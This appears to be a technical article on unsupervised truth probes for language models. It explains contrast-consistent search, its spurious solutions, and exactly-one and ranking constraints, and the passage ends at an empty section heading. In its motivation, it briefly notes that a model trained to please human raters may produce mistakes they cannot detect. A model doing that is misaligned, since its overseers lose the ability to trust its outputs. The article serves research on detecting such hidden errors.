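# Exactly-one and ranking constraints in unsupervised truth probes

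## How a probe is trained on negation pairs, and how it can go wrong

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations without changing the model. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight, add up the products and check whether the total is above or below a threshold. If a probe can sort true statements from false ones this way, the activations contain some signal that correlates with truth, whether or not the model's output reflects it.

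Training a truth probe usually takes statements that people have already labelled true or false. This works for capital cities and sums, but not where people don't know the answer or get it wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, pointed out that a model that learns to imitate human text may pick up human mistakes, and a model that learns to please human raters may produce mistakes the raters can't detect. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, still give much the same reason for wanting methods that need no labels. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, add that such methods avoid assuming that what the model represents as true matches what the labellers thought was true.

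Logical constraints can replace labels in training a probe. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues, looks for a probe that assigns them probabilities that sum to one. It is also true that exactly one option in a well-made multiple-choice question is correct, and that a list of countries has one correct order by size. Stricter constraints like these might leave a probe fewer ways to be wrong, but whether they do depends on how CCS works and how it fails.

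### CCS step by step

Training starts with a set of yes-no questions without labeled answers. The researcher writes out each question with both answers to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes each text separately, and the researcher records the activations at the last word, usually from a single layer. This gives two lists of numbers, φ⁺ for the "Yes" text and φ⁻ for the "No" text.

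These two lists differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, but the first is large and easy to find. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, then does the same for the "No" texts with their own average. After this normalisation, the two groups no longer form separate clusters. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which matters less. In another version of the paper, they note that CCS doesn't work without subtracting the mean.

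The probe then maps each normalised list to a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ·φ + b)

Here θ is the list of weights, b is a single added number (the bias), and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes large positive totals towards 1, large negative totals towards 0, and turns a total of zero into 0.5. Write p⁺ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ for the probability that the "No" text is true. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

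L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second, the confidence term, is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Training adjusts θ and b to lower the average of L over all the pairs. Because the result depends on the random starting weights, Burns and colleagues ran the training ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which also needs no labels.

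After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". They rarely agree exactly, so CCS averages them. For example, if p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, the average is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. Here is the same calculation for three simpler pairs.

| (p⁺, p⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
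| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The loss needs a confidence term because a probe that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every pair is perfectly consistent but useless. It also needs the consistency term because the confidence term alone is minimized by (0, 0), which would mean the statement and its negation are both false.

In the original tests, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. (Burns and colleagues left a sixth model, T0, out of the average because its training had included most of the datasets.) Asking the models directly and correcting for any general leaning towards one answer gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with a string of absurd questions and answers. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly,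 while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seems to pick up something the output hides, though Burns and colleagues cautioned that the prefix may simply have confused the model, since a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect.

It is tempting to read p⁺ as the model's degree of belief. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, advise against this. On one dataset the probe's outputs looked far more confident on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder (the half that reads the input) than on those from its decoder (the half that writes the answer), yet accuracy was 52.3% on the encoder and 97.8% on the decoder. They also show that the final answer depends on less than the loss suggests. The averaged prediction exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ exceeds p⁻, which happens exactly when

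θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) > 0

The bias cancels, and so does anything that shifts both activations by the same amount. Only the difference between the two texts counts.

### Four spurious solutions

A probe can reach a low loss without tracking truth. Such a probe is a spurious solution, and four kinds matter when comparing constraints.

The *even split* gives every text a probability of 0.5. A linear probe can do this by setting all its weights and its bias to zero. The confidence term discourages this by giving the even split a loss of 0.25 per pair. However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. As a result, a probe that must give every text the same number does best at 0.4, where the loss is 0.20. Their corrected version uses the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which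 removes this asymmetry. Under both versions, a probe that gives every text the same number still has a loss above zero, so any probe with confident, opposite answers beats it.

The *constant solution* classifies every "Yes" text as true and every "No" text as false. Each pair then sits at (1, 0) and the loss is zero, so neither loss term penalises this solution and normalisation has to prevent it. Normalisation subtracts each group's mean, so for a linear probe the average of θ·φ is zero over both the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts, and the average input to the sigmoid is b for both groups. Putting every "Yes" text above 0.5 would require a positive b and putting every "No" text below 0.5 would require a negative b, so no linear probe can do both on its training texts. It could still classify *most* of the "Yes" texts as true if their activations are lopsided around the average, and a nonlinear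 probe could use differences in the shape of the two groups. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly describe normalisation as only partly removing the label.

A probe can also fail through the *exchange of true and false*. Flipping the sign of θ and b in a perfect truth probe turns the pair (0.9, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.9), which has the same loss of 0.01 but gives the opposite answer. This is the sign ambiguity of CCS, and no part of the training is meant to resolve it. Burns and colleagues describe a way to resolve it in an appendix. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false sentence. The side where the probe puts that sentence is the false side. This requires a model that can evaluate the joined sentence, and Burns and colleagues present it as possible in principle. For their results, they scored both signs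 against the labels and reported the better one.

Most later work, including *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), also uses labels to choose the probe's sign. Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that best ranks statements labeled true above those labeled false. The training is unsupervised, but the reported accuracy includes one bit of supervision. Choosing the sign this way also keeps accuracy on a yes-no test from falling below 50%. Even 50% is too low a baseline, because in tests by Fry and colleagues, untrained probes with random weights averaged about 64%, against 71% for CCS.

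The last kind is an *unrelated feature*. Suppose a probe answers "Yes" whenever a question mentions an animal and "No" otherwise. It gives (1, 0) on "Are cats mammals?" and (0, 1) on "Is 22+59=237?", and both answers happen to be right. It also gives (1, 0) on "Are cats fish?", which is wrong, but the loss is still zero. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-no feature of the questions, and in their experiments probes did pick up planted features such as a stated opinion.

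Burns and colleagues knew of this possibility, but bet that few features inside a language model behave as truth does under negation. The probe's linearity gives that bet some support. Only the difference φ⁺ − φ⁻ matters, so a trace of "this question is about an animal" that is identical in both texts cancels out. A linear probe can use the feature only if it changes the activations differently after "Yes" than after "No". How often that happens is an empirical question. Schouten and Bloem expect the same consistency under negation from any binary feature that differs between the two texts, of which truth is only one.

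### What picks the winner

If many probes reach a low loss, something other than the constraint must determine which one training finds. Schouten and Bloem tested this by removing one term of the loss at a time, using activations from Llama 2 7B on datasets where CCS was already known to work. Their probes reached 93% on Amazon reviews and 87% on IMDB film reviews with both terms, 94% and 81% with only the confidence term, and 67% and 60% with only the consistency term.

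The obvious explanation is that probes without a confidence term collapse into the even split. So Schouten and Bloem blocked that route by other means, fixing the length of θ and removing directions in which the data do not vary at all. Accuracy with the consistency term alone stayed low, at 64% and 58%. The confidence term must be doing something else, and their explanation is that it pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. In a well-built set of contrast pairs, truth is often one of those directions. (Their probes have no bias, so after normalisation the confidence term alone can't push every text to 0.)

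An older result supports the same conclusion. Burns and colleagues also tried using the direction in which the differences φ⁺ − φ⁻ vary most, with no consistency term. This scored 70.1%, about one point below CCS.

These two results suggest that CCS gets much of its accuracy from the contrast pairs, which rely on negation, and little from the consistency term, which enforces the constraint during training, at least on datasets where truth is already prominent. Replacing only the consistency term with a richer constraint than negation would therefore strengthen the part of CCS that contributed least. The richer constraint could still help on harder datasets, where another feature is more prominent than truth and the training objective has to rule it out.

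### From two answers to many

In a footnote to the original paper, Burns and colleagues explain that the answers need not be "Yes" and "No": "we only require that there are two mutually exclusive answers". Their example is "positive" and "negative" for judging the sentiment of a review. They add that the set-up easily extends to evaluating a set of statements instead of answering a set of questions. The footnote does not extend CCS to three or more answers, and the paper lists both adding further consistency constraints and going beyond yes-no questions as future work. When a dataset had more than two categories, the researchers reduced the choice to two. For DBpedia, whose texts fall under fourteen topics, each question offered the correct topic and one wrong topic drawn at random.

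The footnote's condition is also slightly too weak. The two answers must cover all the possibilities as well as exclude each other, because otherwise both can be wrong. For "Is the capital of Australia Sydney or Melbourne?", the correct probabilities are (0, 0), but CCS assigns that pair a loss of 1.

The exactly-one constraint requires that, among any number of options, no two are both true (mutual exclusivity) and at least one is true (exhaustiveness). For the question "Which planet is the largest?" with the options Mars, Jupiter, Venus and Mercury, a contrast group of four texts, one for each option, replaces the contrast pair. A probe that satisfies the constraint gives one of the four texts a probability near 1 and each of the other three a probability near 0.

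Rankings must be transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of ordering Russia, Canada, China and the United States by size. One can break the list into yes-no questions, such as whether Russia is larger than Canada, and train CCS on them directly. But the negation constraint applies to each question separately, so a probe can satisfy it while putting Russia above Canada, Canada above China, and China above Russia. The paper develops a family of ranking probes modelled on CCS, called contrast-consistent ranking (CCR). Some of these score each country individually and so place all of them on a single scale.

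All four spurious solutions have counterparts in these settings. An even split gives each planet a probability of 0.25, or gives every country the same score. A constant solution always picks option A, or always favours the country named first in the question. Exchanging true and false marks three planets as correct and one as incorrect, or reverses the ranking of countries. An unrelated feature might be the length of a planet's name, or how often a country appears in the news. Which of these does the exactly-one constraint remove, and which does transitivity remove?

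## What the exactly-one constraint rules out, and what it leaves

One way to compare constraints is to count the true-or-false labelings each one allows. Suppose there are N questions with K options each, and every option is turned into a statement such as "The largest planet is Jupiter". A labeling marks each of the KN statements true or false, and it has zero loss if it satisfies the constraint on every question. Only one labeling is correct, but any other labeling that satisfies the constraint also has zero loss, so the loss alone isn't enough to identify the correct one.

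### Counting the labelings

N questions with K options each give KN statements. If each statement only has to be consistent with its own negation, it can be true or false regardless of the others, so there are 2^(KN) possible labelings. Under the exactly-one constraint, each question has one true option, so there are K^N labelings.

For ten questions with four options each, the two counts are

2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776 and 4^10 = 1,048,576.

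So the exactly-one constraint removes all but about one in a million labelings, and leaves about a million.

This comparison favors multiple choice because it assumes that the alternative is to ask about the same 40 statements without using the link between them. A researcher could instead write 20 unrelated yes-no questions, each with a "Yes" text and a "No" text. These would need 40 texts, as do ten four-option questions with one text per option. Negation would then leave 2^20 labelings, or 1,048,576, the same number that the exactly-one constraint leaves for the ten four-option questions.

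More generally, a group of K texts has K possible labelings. That leaves log₂(K) bits of freedom, or log₂(K)/K bits per text, where one bit is one free yes-no choice.

| Options per question (K) | Bits per question | Bits per text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1.585 | 0.528 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 2.322 | 0.464 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 3.322 | 0.332 |

For the same number of texts, three-option questions rule out slightly fewer labelings than yes-no pairs do. With 12 texts, four three-option questions leave 3^4 = 81 labelings, while six yes-no pairs leave 2^6 = 64. The usual four-option questions also leave 64, so by this measure they have no advantage over yes-no pairs. Only questions with five or more options leave fewer.

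But the count weights all wrong labelings equally, and a probe can only find labelings that match something in the activations. The exactly-one constraint is better at ruling out these labelings. Consider a property unrelated to the question, such as whether an option is a word of foreign origin. If each option is paired only with its own negation, any such property passes. Under exactly-one, the property must hold for exactly one option in every question. If it holds for each of four options independently with probability q, it holds for exactly one of them with probability 4q(1 − q)³, which peaks at 0.42 when q = 0.25. Over ten questions, the chance of passing is at most 0.42^10, or about 1 in 5,600.

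Some features always satisfy the exactly-one constraint because they pick out one option by construction, and these are the features to worry about in a multiple-choice probe. Examples are being the longest option, coming last alphabetically, and being the option that a person named in the prompt believes is correct.

### Writing the constraint as a loss

CCS has a consistency term and a confidence term, and both need a version for K options. A probe assigns the K options of a question probabilities p₁, …, p_K. Each comes from its own sigmoid, so the probabilities need not sum to one.

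In a Stanford course project, Zancaneli, Hernández and Pfeffer, in *Adapting the Contrast-Consistent Search Method to Multiclass Classification*, keep the squared consistency term and replace the confidence term with a squared entropy:

L = (1 − Σ pₖ)² + (−Σ pₖ log pₖ)²

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. −p log p is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the second term pushes each output towards 0 or 1. The probe's answer is the option with the highest probability.

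Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, use a similar loss in a system called LOVER. It has a language model produce several chains of reasoning for a question, groups them by final answer, and treats each distinct answer as an option. The exactly-one part of its loss is

L = (Σ pₖ − 1)² + H(p̂), where p̂ₖ = pₖ / Σ pⱼ

H is the Shannon entropy, and dividing by the sum makes p̂ a probability distribution. Wang and colleagues added the entropy term because, with the squared term alone, the probabilities drifted towards equal values.

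A third approach starts from logic. "Exactly one option is true" means "the first is true and the others are false, or the second is true and the others are false", and so on. Wang and colleagues try this version too, using the product t-norm, a rule that replaces "and" with multiplication. The case where only option k is true then gets the value

cₖ = pₖ × Π (1 − pⱼ), with the product running over all the other options j.

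The matching rule for "or" combines these values into 1 − Π (1 − cₖ). The loss is the negative logarithm of the result.

The last version is older than CCS. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, imagine drawing each option as true or false at random, independently, with the probabilities the network gives. Their semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the draw satisfies the constraint. For exactly-one, this is

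L = −log Σ cₖ

This version differs from the t-norm version only in adding the cₖ. Adding is correct because no two of these cases can happen together, whereas the t-norm rule for "or" subtracts an overlap that doesn't exist.

All four losses reach zero at the same K points, the one-hot vectors, in which one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. For the first entropy loss, zero entropy means every output is 0 or 1, and for the second it means only one output is nonzero. In both cases the outputs must also sum to 1, which leaves only the one-hot vectors. For the two logical losses, if some p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the random draw for that option can come out either way. With the other draws fixed, at most one of those outcomes leaves exactly one option true, so the chance of success is below 1. The choice of loss therefore affects how a probe reaches a one-hot vector and where it can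 get stuck, but not which labelings survive.

The values below are for K = 4 and use natural logarithms. The last row extends CCS in the most literal way, by adding the square of the smallest probability to the sum-to-one term.

| Loss | One-hot (1, 0, 0, 0) | Even split (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | Two-way tie (½, ½, 0, 0) | All false (0, 0, 0, 0) | Three true (1, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared entropy (Zancaneli and colleagues) | 0 | 1.92 | 0.48 | 1 | 4 |
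| Normalised entropy (Wang and colleagues) | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1 to 2.39 | 5.10 |
| Product t-norm | 0 | 1.02 | 0.83 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Semantic loss (Xu and colleagues) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.69 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Literal CCS, with min(p)² | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

For the even split, each cₖ is 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.105 and the four add up to 0.42, so the semantic loss is −log 0.42 ≈ 0.86. The normalised entropy is undefined at (0, 0, 0, 0) because it divides zero by zero. Near that point, the loss is about 2.39 if the four probabilities are equal and about 1 if one is much larger than the rest.

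The last row shows that the CCS confidence term doesn't work for more than two options. With two options, a smallest probability of 0 forces the other to be 1, but with four it only rules out one option. The ties (½, ½, 0, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) therefore both have zero loss. Using the *second-largest* probability instead fixes this. In a pair it is the same as the smallest, and in a larger group it is zero only if every option but one is at zero. The two-way tie would then have a loss of 0.25.

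The squared-entropy loss has a different problem, which is that it is higher for the even split (1.92) than for calling everything false (1). For a probe that gives every text the same number, the loss is lowest at about 0.02, where it is 0.94. CCS has a milder form of this bias, since its loss is lower at 0.4 than at 0.5. Reducing the weight of the entropy term helps. Zancaneli and colleagues tried several weights, and with a weight of 0.3 the best constant output rises to about 0.19, close to the correct value of 0.25.

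A squared loss also makes the all-false corner harder to leave than the semantic loss does. Suppose a probe gives all four options a probability of 0.001. Raising the bias b should help, but the sigmoid is nearly flat there, so the slope of (Σp − 1)² with respect to b is only about −0.008. The slope of the semantic loss at the same point is about −1, because the logarithm cancels the flatness of the sigmoid.

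The value of the t-norm version depends on how one writes the constraint, a weakness that Xu and colleagues designed semantic loss to avoid. Exactly-one can also be written as "at least one option is true, and no two are both true". This sentence is logically equivalent, but applying the product rules to it gives the even split a loss of 0.77 instead of 1.02. Xu and colleagues had a worse problem with a related kind of fuzzy logic. One way of writing the constraint gave a value of 1 whatever the network predicted, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so they couldn't train with either. Semantic loss gives equivalent sentences the same value, and they prove that it is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies their axioms for such a loss.

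Xu and colleagues used semantic loss alongside labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 labeled images reached 78.5% accuracy, and adding semantic loss on the unlabeled images raised this to 98.4%. Replacing semantic loss with a plain entropy term gave 96.3%, so most of the gain came from encouraging confident predictions, which both terms do. The 100 labels determine which of the network's ten outputs stands for which digit, and an unsupervised probe has nothing that does this.

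In *RFC: possible ways to expand on discovering latent knowledge*, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues suggested that larger groups might make the confidence term unnecessary. They wanted to drop the term because a real degree of belief needn't be near 0 or 1. Without the term, a probe can output 0.5 for every text in a set of yes-no pairs. Adding questions with more than two options rules this out, since four outputs of 0.5 sum to 2 instead of 1.

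The exactly-one constraint rules out a constant output only if the groups differ in size. If every question has four options, a constant 0.25 satisfies the constraint, just as a constant 0.5 does for pairs. If the data mix pairs with groups of four, no single number fits both. A probe could still give 0.5 in pairs and 0.25 in fours if it could tell the formats apart, but a linear probe can't do this when the researcher has normalised each answer label separately in each format. The average input to the sigmoid is then the probe's bias, b, in both formats, but a constant output of 0.5 needs b = 0 and a constant output of 0.25 needs b = −1.10.

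### Telling true from false

Under negation, a probe and its mirror image have the same loss. Under exactly-one with three or more options, they don't. Reversing the signs of θ and b changes every probability p into 1 − p, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). If the original probabilities sum to one, the reversed ones sum to

Σ (1 − pₖ) = K − 1

This equals 1 only when K = 2. With four options, the reversed version of a perfect probe outputs (0, 1, 1, 1), which is the "three true" case in the table with the order changed. Its squared sum-to-one loss is (K − 2)² = 4, and its semantic loss is infinite. The constraint thus determines which side is true, the one bit that CCS usually takes from labels. It can do this because a group of four contains one true text and three false ones, so the true side is the smaller one, whereas the two sides of a yes-no pair are the same size.

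Burns and colleagues got the same bit from conjunctions, which are lopsided in the same way because "P and Q" is false for three of the four combinations of truth values. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang also use the logic of conjunction to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. Multiple choice has the advantage that the model doesn't need to evaluate a compound sentence.

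However, this argument only covers a probe with the signs of both θ and b reversed, and training can set b to any value. Suppose that θ·φ measures the model's estimate of how true each option is, and that this estimate is not the same for all the wrong options for "Which planet is the largest?"

| | Jupiter | Venus | Mars | Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth score θ·φ | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Truth probe, σ(score − 3) | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
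| Fully reversed probe, σ(−score + 3) | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Reversed probe with shifted bias, σ(−score − 3) | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.953 |

The fully reversed probe has probabilities that sum to 2.95, and every loss penalises it. But the probe in the last row has the same four probabilities as the truth probe in a different order, so its loss is identical even though it selects "Mercury", the least true-looking option. The exactly-one constraint therefore replaces the ambiguity between true and false with one between most true and least true.

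For this to happen across a whole dataset, a single bias has to separate the lowest score from the second-lowest in every question. That is plausible if the test writers gave each question one absurd option and two tempting ones, but much less plausible if all the wrong options are equally wrong, with scores such as (6, 0, 0, 0). A reversed probe then always gives the three wrong options the same probability, so it can't single one out. Its best output is roughly (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which has a semantic loss of 0.81. The literal CCS loss doesn't rule out the reversed probe even here, because it accepts three-way ties.

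Some classifiers replace the separate sigmoids with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities always sum to one. As Xu and colleagues point out, this enforces mutual exclusivity but gives no training signal on unlabeled examples, so a softmax probe would depend entirely on its confidence term. It would also be easier to reverse, so that it favors the worst option in each question. The reversed probe would need only a clear gap between the worst and second-worst option within each question. No shared bias has to fit all the questions, because adding the same number to every score leaves a softmax unchanged.

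### Any choice of options fits

Every rule for picking one option per question satisfies the exactly-one constraint. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for yes-no questions in two theorems, and both extend to K options.

Their first theorem shows that for any yes-no feature of the questions, there is a probe with zero loss that predicts exactly that feature. If h is the function that assigns 1 to questions with the feature and 0 to the rest, the probe is p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0. The confidence term, min(h, 1 − h)², is also 0 because h is always 0 or 1. The averaged prediction is (h + 1 − (1 − h))/2 = h.

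For K options, let h assign each question a number from 1 to K, and define pₖ = 1 if h = k and pₖ = 0 otherwise. Each question's probabilities then form a one-hot vector (one 1 and K − 1 zeros), all the losses above are zero, and the probe predicts h. There are K^N such functions, the same number as in the count.

For example, h could choose option A when a question mentions an animal and option B otherwise. This rule satisfies the exactly-one constraint on every question but has nothing to do with the right answer.

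The second theorem concerns imperfect probes, which matter more in practice because a sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1. Farquhar and colleagues start from any probe p and any target classifier g. Wherever p's answer differs from g's, they replace each probability in the pair with one minus its value. The new probe has the same loss as p and gives the same answers as g. Suppose p outputs (0.8, 0.3), for an averaged prediction of 0.75, and g's answer is "No". The replacement is (0.2, 0.7), with an averaged prediction of 0.25. The consistency term is 0.01 both times. The original CCS confidence term falls from 0.3² = 0.09 to 0.2² = 0.04, so the theorem uses the corrected term, which is 0.04 both times.

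This construction fails for K ≥ 3 because replacing every p with 1 − p breaks sum-to-one, but swapping two probabilities works. For each question, the swap exchanges the highest probability in p with the probability of the option that g picks, and leaves the rest unchanged. If p gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and g picks the third option, the new output is (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1). The loss stays the same because every loss in the table depends only on which probabilities occur, not on their order. Swapping also proves the two-option case, and that proof doesn't need the corrected confidence term. Exchanging the probabilities in (0.8, 0.3) gives (0.3, 0.8), which has the same original CCS loss and an averaged prediction of 0.25.

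The reversed probe in the planet example is one such rearrangement. The theorem allows a different rearrangement for each question, so there are K^N possible labelings rather than the two that a single sign ambiguity would give.

Adding more constraints within each question doesn't change this. LOVER's full loss has three parts: each "This is a true answer" text must disagree with its "This is a false answer" counterpart, chains of reasoning with the same final answer must get the same probability, and only one final answer can be correct. All three parts are zero if the chains for one final answer are all marked correct and all other chains are marked incorrect, whichever answer is chosen.

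A constraint that links different questions might help. In a later post for the same team as the RFC, Hänni suggests looking for a feature that obeys all the rules of logic or probability, including negation. Take two unrelated statements P and Q. They and their negations make four texts, and the combinations "P and Q", "P and not Q", "not P and Q" and "neither P nor Q" make four more. The truth values of P and Q determine the rest, so the eight texts share 2 bits, or 0.25 bits per text, half of what either a yes-no pair or a four-option question leaves. But P and Q are as free as before, since logic alone doesn't determine whether cats are mammals. The extra sentences only help by excluding features that don't combine the way truth does. This approach also assumes that the model understands the combined sentences as intended, so Hänni suggests using a selected set of rules and sentences.

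Hänni sees the same difficulty with other concepts. One could try to find a model's preferences by looking for a feature that compares gambles according to the standard axioms of rational choice. But comparing gambles by the expected value of *any* quantity satisfies those axioms, whether or not that quantity reflects the model's preferences.

Farquhar and colleagues expect richer constraints to rule out the most trivial distractors but not the beliefs of other people. They argue that a language model has to predict what many different people would say, so it probably represents what they believe, and a person's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth. Someone who thinks that Saturn is the largest planet also thinks that Jupiter isn't. They acknowledge that this argument is speculative, but counting the options that each property holds for supports it. The exactly-one constraint is effective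 against properties that hold for a random number of options, but a person answering a multiple-choice question picks one, so that person's beliefs satisfy the constraint.

### What normalisation has to do

Two constant solutions show how the constraint and normalisation rule out different probes. The first is a probe that calls every option true. With zero weights and a large positive bias, it gives every text a probability near 1. Normalisation doesn't rule this out, because zero weights ignore the activations. The exactly-one constraint does, because the probabilities of four options sum to about 4, giving a squared loss of about (4 − 1)² = 9.

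Wang and colleagues found a version of this solution when they removed the exactly-one part of LOVER's loss. The verifier tended to give every "This is a true answer" text a score of 1 and every "This is a false answer" text a score of 0. These scores satisfy negation perfectly but don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A normalisation step would have made this solution harder to reach, but they describe none, so in their system the exactly-one term had to prevent it.

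The second constant solution always picks option A, giving (1, 0, 0, 0) on every question. This satisfies the exactly-one constraint, so normalisation has to rule it out. Zancaneli and colleagues normalise the texts for each option letter separately. As with yes-no pairs, the mean of a linear probe's θ·φ + b is then b for every letter. Always picking A would require b to be positive for the A texts and negative for the rest, which is impossible because the probe uses the same b for all of them.

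How many other labelings does normalisation remove? Possibly none. Suppose that the training texts have linearly independent activations, meaning that no text's list of activations is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many activations as texts. Leaving the rescaling aside, weights then exist that produce any set of totals before normalisation, and subtracting the averages only forces each letter's totals to average b. Now choose any labeling in which no letter is correct every time, and set b = −10:

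- If a letter is never correct, give all its texts a total of −10.
- If a letter is correct in a fraction f of the questions, give its texts a total of 10 when it is correct and −10(1 + f)/(1 − f) when it isn't.

In the second case the average is 10f − 10(1 + f) = −10, as required. Every correct text ends up at 10 and every incorrect one at −10 or below, so the loss is almost zero, and scaling up all the totals brings it arbitrarily close to zero. Normalisation therefore excludes only the K constant labelings. For ten four-option questions, that leaves 1,048,572 of the 1,048,576 labelings, including those that pick A in nine of the ten questions.

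A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 activations could in principle fit any non-constant answer key for up to 1,024 four-option questions in this way. With more questions, it can produce only some of the labelings and has to use directions that work across many texts at once.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a zero-loss probe exists for every labeling, but they caution that a linear probe may be unable to express it, and that training may never find it even if one can. The counting argument therefore doesn't establish which probe training will find. That depends on the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the language model, and they know of no argument that any of these favours the truth. A direction that encodes "A for animals, B otherwise" may be of no use to a model. The option that a person in the prompt prefers is a more realistic candidate, because the model needs that information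 to predict what the person will say next.

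## What ordering constraints rule out, and what they leave

"Russia is larger than Canada" and "Canada is larger than Russia" can't both be true, and one must be true unless the countries are the same size. The two statements form a negation pair even though neither contains the word "not". A list of n items contains one such pair for every two items, n(n − 1)/2 in all, and transitivity links the pairs. If two items tie, both statements are false and no longer form a negation pair, and Stoehr and colleagues leave out lists that contain ties.

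### Counting the orders

If each pair of n items only has to satisfy negation, either item can win each comparison regardless of the others, which gives 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible sets of verdicts. Transitivity leaves only the n! sets that match an ordering of the items.

| Items | Pairs | Sets of verdicts | Orders | Share that transitivity keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
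| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 8 | 28 | 268,435,456 | 40,320 | 1 in 6,658 |
| 10 | 45 | about 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3,628,800 | 1 in 9.7 million |

With three items, transitivity rules out only two sets of verdicts. One puts A above B, B above C and C above A, and the other is the same cycle reversed. The remaining six sets are the six possible orders. In longer lists, checking every group of three is enough, because any set of verdicts that contains a longer cycle also contains a cycle of three.

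The freedom that an ordering constraint leaves per text depends on which texts the researcher gives the language model. Comparing five countries in pairs takes 20 texts, a "Yes" and a "No" text for each of ten questions. The 120 possible orders amount to log₂(120) ≈ 6.9 bits of freedom, or 0.35 bits per text, compared with 0.5 for unrelated yes-no questions. If the researcher instead writes one text per country, as in most of the CCR methods, the same 6.9 bits are spread over five texts. That leaves 1.4 bits per text, which is more than the 0.5 that negation leaves.

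Transitivity is good at ruling out features of the *comparison*. Suppose a probe always picks the country named first, and the researcher chose at random which country to name first in each question. The verdicts are then coin tosses, and the chance that they form an order is 12% for five countries and about one in ten million for ten. Transitivity does not rule out most features of the *items*, because those features also put the items in an order.

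### Comparing items in pairs

The simplest ranking probe changes only the prompt. The researcher asks "Is Russia more in terms of size than Canada?", adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and trains a probe with the CCS loss from the first section. Eight items give 28 such questions, or 56 if the researcher asks about each pair in both orders.

Asking about each pair of countries in both orders matters because normalisation rules out any solution that gives every question the same answer. If every question named the larger country first, the correct answers would all be "Yes". With both orders, exactly half the correct answers are "Yes".

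The CCS loss treats each question separately, so it doesn't require the answer to reverse when the countries are exchanged, or the answers to be transitive. For eight countries, 2^56 (about 7.2 × 10¹⁶) sets of answers to the 56 questions have zero loss. Requiring reversal would leave 2^28 sets, and also requiring transitivity would leave 40,320.

To rank items with such a probe, Stoehr and colleagues give each item a point for every comparison it wins and sort the items by points, breaking ties by the sum of each item's raw scores. This always produces a list, but the list doesn't show whether the comparisons were circular. If Russia beats Canada, Canada beats China and China beats Russia, each has one point and the tie-break decides their order.

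One could add transitivity to the training loss. Write p(A, B) for the probability that A ranks above B. In any order of three items, p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) is 1 or 2, whereas a circle gives 0 or 3, so the loss could penalise sums outside the range from 1 to 2. Only in this setting would transitivity exclude something the probe can otherwise produce, but none of the CCR losses includes such a term.

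### Giving each item a score

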